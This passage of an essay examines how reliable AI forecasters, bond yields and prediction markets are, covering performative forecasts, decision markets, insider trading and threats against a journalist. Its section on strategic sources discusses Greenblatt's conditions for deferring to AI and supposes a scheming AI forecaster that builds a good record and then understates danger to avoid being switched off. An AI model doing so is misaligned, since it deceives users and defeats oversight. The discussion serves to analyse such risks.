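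Traders usually profit from correcting a mistaken price, but they have little to gain from correcting one that misjudges the risk of extinction. A fund manager who sold bonds because she expected extinction would lose her clients' money in every year that the world survived and other investors didn't change their minds. An investor who foresees a boom, however, will be alive to enjoy the profits. Interest rates are therefore better evidence about expected growth than about extinction risk, and a user can't tell from the rate alone how much of it reflects each.

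### Bond yields around model releases

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

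To test whether this could be chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields moved around those dates. After correction for the number of bonds tested, the p-value was 0.039 for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release and 0.132 for 30 days. The evidence is stronger when they sort the releases by whether the median Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier or later. It moved earlier for 17 releases, and the fall in yields around those was clear (p = 0.007 for the shorter window). It moved later for the other 13, and yields did not change significantly.

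If yields reflect beliefs as Chow and colleagues suggest, news of faster progress apparently made investors expect less growth or less danger. This was the main interpretation in the September 2025 version, which used releases from 2023 and 2024. On that model, the average release lowered expected growth, or lowered the annual probability of "doom" (extinction) or "bliss" (an economy without scarcity) by about 0.21 percentage points, or did some of both.

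The July 2026 version puts the second figure at 0.098 points and expresses more doubt about the model. Over 30 releases, that adds up to nearly 3 points a year. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start with a chance of doom or bliss of at least 3% a year, or about 26% over a decade. It is hard to believe that bond investors thought so in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

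They also found evidence that a change in the chance of doom or bliss can't be the whole explanation. Neither ordinary nor inflation-protected bonds would be worth anything after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should move the prices of both by the same proportion. But at long maturities, the prices of ordinary bonds rose relative to those of inflation-protected bonds.

The newer version therefore gives more space to explanations from other economists. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares and away from the households whose saving sets bond prices. It may enrich people who save most of what they gain, which would increase demand for safe assets. Or it may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the cost of insuring against a US default didn't change much around the releases. Under some of these explanations, yields would fall even as investors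 came to expect more growth.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, that investors react to AI news in ways that affect assets outside the technology industry. The results don't show whether the market had become more or less optimistic about AI.

The pattern also depends on which models are included. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 models, 23 of them "open-weight", which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of open ones. Across all 47, the effect was close to zero.

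Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely, or that they lead more companies to borrow and invest. One type of release may also have happened to coincide with other news. Björkegren found that yields responded in much the same way whether the Metaculus date moved earlier or later, but in Andrews and Farboodi's newer sample the direction mattered a great deal. Andrews and Farboodi also report that their results were similar after they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. It is too soon to treat these yields as a forecast, because two careful analyses of overlapping data disagree about what makes them fall.

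### A treaty with a 1% chance

Scott Alexander tried out two AI forecasters for Astral Codex Ten. He asked them how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1%, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The low forecasts were unwelcome, because the movement he belongs to had recently put much of its money and energy into bringing about such a treaty, and he had to decide what to do with them.

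He set the answers aside. He reasoned that AI forecasters had proved reliable on questions such as who will win the next election, and that this question was outside the range of things they are probably good at. He added that AI experts, including many people worried about safety, had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. But he was uneasy about rejecting the systems "the first time they really challenge my worldview".

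There is a good case for his decision. A treaty of this kind has no close precedent, so it falls under Lange's exception for questions outside a source's proven area. A forecaster who starts from the base rate for arms control treaties would make the same sort of mistake as the panellists who counted solved Millennium problems. The chance of a treaty also depends on how capable and frightening AI becomes, which superforecasters underestimated in 2022. The two systems' agreement adds little evidence if both run on similar language models.

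The case against is that superforecasters went wrong on test scores, while a treaty depends on what two governments will accept. Forecasters of this type have their longest record on international politics, and the experts who forecast the Olympiad better have no comparable record on diplomacy. So the experts' success with benchmarks gives Alexander a reason to doubt the systems' predictions about future AI, but not much reason to prefer his friends' judgment of the Chinese and American governments.

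His treatment of another question is harder to defend. When FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, he compared the figure with Preseen's 8.8% and a human superforecaster's 5–10%, and was impressed. That question was also about social change many years away, well beyond anything the systems had been tested on. He raised the problem that a question was outside the tested range only when the answer threatened a project he cared about. He also reports no human forecast for the treaty, although he knew whom to ask.

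The likely size of the error also matters. On the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, the experts' average forecast was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%, so the experts' odds were about three times as high. If the two AI systems' odds were too low by the same factor, the chance of a treaty would be about 3% or 6%, depending on the system. The correction could be larger, since even the experts were too low, but he would have to multiply the systems' odds by 99 or 44 to reach 50%. Being outside the tested range is a reason for more uncertainty in both directions, but it doesn't justify returning to whatever figure he had in mind before.

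On balance, he was right not to adopt 1% as his own probability, but he should have given it more weight. A figure in the low single digits would have reflected both the systems' record and its limits. He would not have had to give up hope at that figure, because a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can be worth a great deal of money.

The post gives no deadline for the treaty, and 1% by 2028 would be a very different forecast from 1% by 2050. He could also have asked the systems about events closer to their tested range, such as whether, within a year, the two governments will open formal talks on verifying AI limits or publish a joint statement that mentions data centres. If the systems gave such steps 5% and several happened, he would have evidence that the 1% was too low, and if none did, he would have a reason to take the 1% more seriously.

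## What happens when people act on the aggregator's answer

If the funders of the AI treaty campaign had believed the 1% forecast and withdrawn their money, a treaty would have become even less likely. Aggregators' track records come mostly from questions where the forecasts probably had little effect on the outcome. When large decisions or sums of money depend on a forecast, the forecast can change the outcome, and some people have more to gain from a particular answer.

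### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A prediction is performative if it influences the event it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which drivers then fill. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome changes smoothly with the published forecast, at least one forecast will still be right after publication. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had therefore been too pessimistic in 1928, when he thought performative effects ruled out reliable economic forecasts.

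*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has a formula for elections in which a confident forecast persuades the favourite's supporters to stay at home:

chance after publication = w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × p, where w = 4 × (forecast − 0.5)²

If a candidate has a 90% chance of winning when nobody publishes a forecast, and a forecaster publishes 90%, the chance falls to 64%. The accurate forecast is about 78%, because publishing it lowers the chance to the same figure.

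But a forecaster who wants a good Brier score shouldn't publish 78%. If she publishes 70%, fewer supporters stay at home and the candidate's chance is 84%. Her forecast is 14 points too low, yet her expected score improves from 0.173 to 0.156 because the result is easier to predict. The Brier score is strictly proper only when forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts when forecasts affect events.

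Sometimes no forecast can be right. In Boeken and colleagues' simplified example, a government imposes social distancing if the published chance of a large Covid wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to no wave, while a forecast of 50% or less makes a wave certain. A forecaster can avoid this problem by forecasting each case separately, giving a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both forecasts stay correct whatever the government does.

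A single figure is also dangerous when someone uses it to decide whether to take precautions. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster without a certain safeguard and a 1% chance with it. An aggregator that is 90% sure the company will use the safeguard should put the overall risk at 1.9%. If the company takes this as proof that the system is safe and drops the safeguard, the risk rises to 10%. The forecast was accurate when it was made, but only because the company was then likely to use the safeguard.

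Acting on warnings can also make the source that gave them look less accurate than it was. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors predict an illness partly to prevent it. If a source gives each of ten faults a 30% chance of causing an accident, and engineers repair all ten, none of them will cause one. Anyone who scored the forecasts without knowing about the repairs would probably conclude that the source had overestimated the risks, since ten independent events with a 30% chance each have only a 3% chance of all not happening.

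An aggregator's influence can also make its record look better than it deserves. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to find forecasts that are calibrated despite their influence, but that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. In an extreme case, depositors might believe a bank-rating service so completely that a bank's chance of a run equals whatever the service publishes. The service would then be perfectly calibrated if it published 50% for every bank, which would cause runs on half of them, or 0% for every bank, which would cause none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for finding out what is going to happen and "steering" for moving events towards the forecast, and a calibration score does not distinguish between the two.

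### When a conditional forecast gives bad advice

The separate forecasts for Covid worked because the government's decision affected the wave but gave no other information about it. Real decisions usually do give other information, because people make them for reasons. In a footnote on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines asking an AI forecaster which of two Democrats would be more likely to win the presidency if nominated. It gives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing congresswoman, a 90% chance and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, 50%. The AI's reasoning is that the party would nominate a socialist mainly during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans and elect almost any Democrat.

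The table shows how Newsom could still be the stronger candidate. Only the 90% and 50% come from Alexander, and the other numbers are one possible set that would produce those percentages. The table covers 100 possible futures, 26 of which contain a crisis.

| | Newsom | Ocasio-Cortez |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning in a crisis | 98% | 95% |
| Chance of winning without a crisis | 45% | 40% |
| Nominations in the 26 crisis futures | 8 | 18 |
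| Nominations in the 74 other futures | 72 | 2 |
| Chance of winning, given nomination | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of winning if the party chose this candidate in every future | 59% | 54% |

A party that took the 90% as advice would pick the weaker candidate. The forecast correctly describes the futures in which the party nominates Ocasio-Cortez, but the party needs to know what effect its choice would have. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight compares this to the evidence on vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest the vitamin itself does little.

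Randomising the decision would solve the problem here as well. If the party drew its nominee by lot, a crisis would be equally likely whichever name came up, so the conditional forecasts would be 59% and 54%.

Robin Hanson, who proposed using conditional markets to guide decisions (which he calls futarchy), thinks the flaw can be avoided without a lottery. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he blames it on new information arriving after traders set the price but before somebody decides. He discusses an experiment with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. A day before the market closes, the organiser reveals which kind B is, then flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

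Before the announcement, traders rightly bid B well above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. A bet on B could hardly lose, because if B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse, nobody would flip it, and the traders would get their money back. The same reasoning would push B's price close to $1 even if B had only a 20% chance of being the heads coin, so someone who chose a coin by the early prices could end up with a 20% chance of heads instead of the 60% chance with A.

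Hanson's remedy is to decide immediately after the prices form, and to let people who know what the decision-maker knows trade beforehand. If the right time to decide is uncertain, he would run a fresh market at each possible date with "wait" as one of the options. This should work for a company board with a fixed meeting, but it is harder to apply to a government deciding whether to restrict AI, because new information arrives every week and nobody controls the timing.

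Traders can also profit from misleading a decision-maker who always picks the option with the best price. Suppose the market gives plan A a 70% chance of success and plan B 30%, and a trader knows that the real figures are 72% and 60%. She would earn almost nothing by correcting A's price and far more by correcting B's, but only if the decision-maker chooses B, since bets on the rejected plan are void. So she pushes A down to 55% and raises B to 60%. The decision-maker then chooses B, the worse plan. She profits on B, and her false report about A costs her nothing because those bets are void.

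According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a rule that gives every option some chance of selection can restore traders' incentive to be honest, even if the chances are as unequal as 99% for the favourite and 1% for the alternative. But *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision-maker must then sometimes take an action that the market expects to be worse. Payments also have to be larger when an unlikely option is selected, about 100 times the normal size for a 1% option, so the organiser risks heavy losses. A firm choosing between hundreds of advertisements can accept these drawbacks, but nobody should release a possibly catastrophic AI system one time in a hundred to keep traders honest.

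A user can ask an AI forecaster what would happen if the party chose Newsom, setting aside what his nomination would reveal. FutureSearch added this kind of question after reading a draft of Alexander's post. Asking it this way is probably the best option for most users, but no outcome can show whether the answer was right, because the party nominates only one person. A system's record on ordinary questions is therefore only indirect evidence that it can separate cause from correlation.

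### Insiders

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. In April the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US market regulator, filed its first complaint about insider trading in event contracts. The CFTC (2026) alleges that between 30 December and 2 January, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier involved in planning the raid, bought more than 436,000 "yes" shares in Polymarket's contract on Maduro being out by the end of January. He allegedly made more than $404,000.

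Prosecutors also brought criminal charges. According to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026), the indictment describes 13 bets costing about $33,000, and Polymarket says it referred the trader to the Justice Department. His trial was due to start on 7 December, according to Cohen's *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* (2026).

The case for allowing such trades is that they move prices towards the truth. The regulator's figures imply that Van Dyke paid about 7 cents for each $1 share. Anyone who read that price as a 7% chance in the last days before the raid was badly misinformed, and an insider's purchases should have raised the price. Hanson's argument for admitting insiders to decision markets is narrower. He wants prices to include the information that will drive a decision before anyone acts on those prices.

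In this case the gain in accuracy was probably small. He paid an average of 7 cents a share, so the price was still low when he bought most of them, and an insider who wants a large profit has a strong reason to keep the price low while buying. The information also reached the market only days before the event, too late for anyone who needed a forecast months ahead. If the price had jumped, Venezuela's government could have seen that too. The CFTC's chairman said that the trades endangered American soldiers.

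Insider trading is easier to defend when the secret is harmless and the trader can't affect the result. An employee of an AI company who bets on the score of a test that has already finished makes the price more accurate and changes nothing else. If she sets a model's release date and bets on that date, she can make her own forecast come true, and other traders are then predicting her bets as much as the company's progress.

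### Threats over how a question resolves

A contract pays out according to a report of an event, and people can pressure whoever writes the report. On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh, and Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, wrote a short item about it. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under Polymarket's rules an intercepted missile didn't count, so those who had bet "no" needed him to report that only fragments had fallen.

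Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, describes what followed. Strangers asked him for a correction, and somebody circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree to one. One bettor offered a journalist he knew a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the story. A man calling himself Haim then wrote that Fabian would make "us" lose $900,000, mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings, and gave him 90 minutes to change the report. *Washington Post* reporters, whose story ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), had seen one of these messages. Fabian refused and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

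This danger differs from the price manipulation that economists have tested in experiments, where the outcome stayed the same and other traders could profit by correcting the price. If Fabian had given in, a wrong report might have decided the contract, and traders who knew what had happened would have lost money. The market's track record would then have included a false outcome as if it were correct.

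Alexander says that such threats are rare and that vague or misleading resolution rules are a bigger problem, which is probably true for now. But the temptation to make them grows with the sums at stake, and many questions about advanced AI depend on one company's announcement or one laboratory's test result. Before relying on a large market, a user should check who decides the outcome and whether several independent reports would have to be wrong for the market to resolve incorrectly.

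### A source that could answer strategically

A trader's motive is usually clear, because she wants her contract to pay, but it is harder to know what an advanced AI system would gain from a particular answer. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asks when people could let AI systems take over nearly all the work of managing AI's dangers, including strategic decisions and the design of safer successors. Handing over that work goes much further than adopting a system's probability estimate, but his conditions also apply to forecasts.

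The systems must not be scheming, which means secretly working against their users. They must do their best on work that nobody can check. They also need good judgement where feedback is poor or absent, as it is for nearly every forecast about the long-term effects of AI. Greenblatt suggests, as a rough target, that they match the best human experts in safety research and strategy.

Part of Greenblatt's plan is to train systems to forecast better than people and to be well calibrated in many subjects. Developers could also compare ways of reasoning by working out what each would have predicted about past events. A track record is evidence of competence, but it doesn't show that the system will use that competence honestly. Greenblatt warns that scheming, tampering with training data, or a system's awareness that it is being tested could make test results highly misleading.

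The statistical argument for trusting a source with a good track record assumes that the next question resembles the old ones. But a strategic source can tell which questions people will soon score. It could give its best estimate on a thousand of these, about elections and interest rates, and understate the danger on the one question that might lead someone to switch it off. An honest source would give the same thousand answers, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a user who began with a 5% suspicion that the source is strategic should still be at 5% after seeing its excellent record.

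Suppose the source then puts the risk from a new AI system at 1%, and she still thinks there is a 5% chance that the source is strategic. If she would put the risk at 20% after learning that it was, her overall probability should be about 2% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%). No number of additional accurate election forecasts would lower that estimate. She would need evidence about the source's motives, from the way developers trained it or from inspecting its computation, or else a second source that doesn't share those motives.

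Greenblatt thinks handing over the work may be the best choice if there is no time for anything safer, although he says a rushed handover would carry huge risks. If the first systems are good enough, they should help make their successors more trustworthy, and he tentatively gives them a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they have about a month's lead over rival projects and other dangers. But that estimate depends on a good start, and he expects behavioural tests to give useful signals without much assurance. He also suggests deferring on some tasks while keeping control of others. This suits forecasting, because a user can rely on a system's forecast of next month's inflation and still ask people about the system's safety.

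A source can also be biased without being strategic. Alexander mentions that a company might build a bias into its model, a government might require one, or one might come from the training text. To check for favouritism, a user could collect 100 independent, resolved questions about setbacks at the model's developer and 100 about setbacks at its rivals. If 40% of the setbacks happened in each group, but the model gave an average probability of 40% for the rivals and 25% for its own developer, the 15-point shortfall would be about three times the standard error and hard to attribute to chance. This test could expose a careless bias, but a strategic source would probably pass it.

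### When everyone asks the same few models

A forecast that is accurate enough for one user can be dangerous if everybody relies on it. For example, 1,000 companies might each have to decide whether a new AI system is safe to connect to their networks, using forecasters that miss a serious flaw 5% of the time. If the system is flawed and the forecasters err independently, about 50 companies will connect it, and the others can warn them. If all 1,000 consult the same model, the average number of mistakes is the same, but there is a 5% chance that every company connects the system and none is left to warn the others. Buying from several suppliers helps less than it should, because the measured errors of leading models are so similar.

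Alexander expects any good AI forecaster to be accurate enough for ordinary purposes. He thinks prediction markets will remain valuable because people will still need a common answer when one person's AI predicts that a president will do well and another's predicts the opposite. He argues that people should believe the AI that wins money from the others, and that anyone who trusts none of them can use the market price. Since AI makes research cheap, he expects hundreds of systems to bet on every question, including many too obscure to attract human experts today.

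This argument is strong when questions resolve quickly and the systems make different mistakes. A model that keeps overrating one party's candidates will lose money to its rivals, and its owners will have to fix it or stop betting. But hundreds of trading systems built on the same three or four models may make similar errors, and if those errors are strongly correlated, adding more systems will hardly make the price more accurate. Alexander hopes that AI forecasters will converge on a shared best method. That would make disputes rarer, but it would also leave fewer traders able to profit from a mistake in that method.

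The systems may also copy the market, as some did on ForecastBench. If such models also did most of the trading, prices and forecasts could agree closely with little new evidence to support either. An exchange could test for this by paying a few people to forecast a random sample of its questions without seeing prices or consulting a model. But on a question about 2040, nobody loses money for being wrong until the question resolves. Until then, a system that bets on AI going well and one that bets on disaster can both keep trading, and the price depends largely on how much money each side is willing to tie up.
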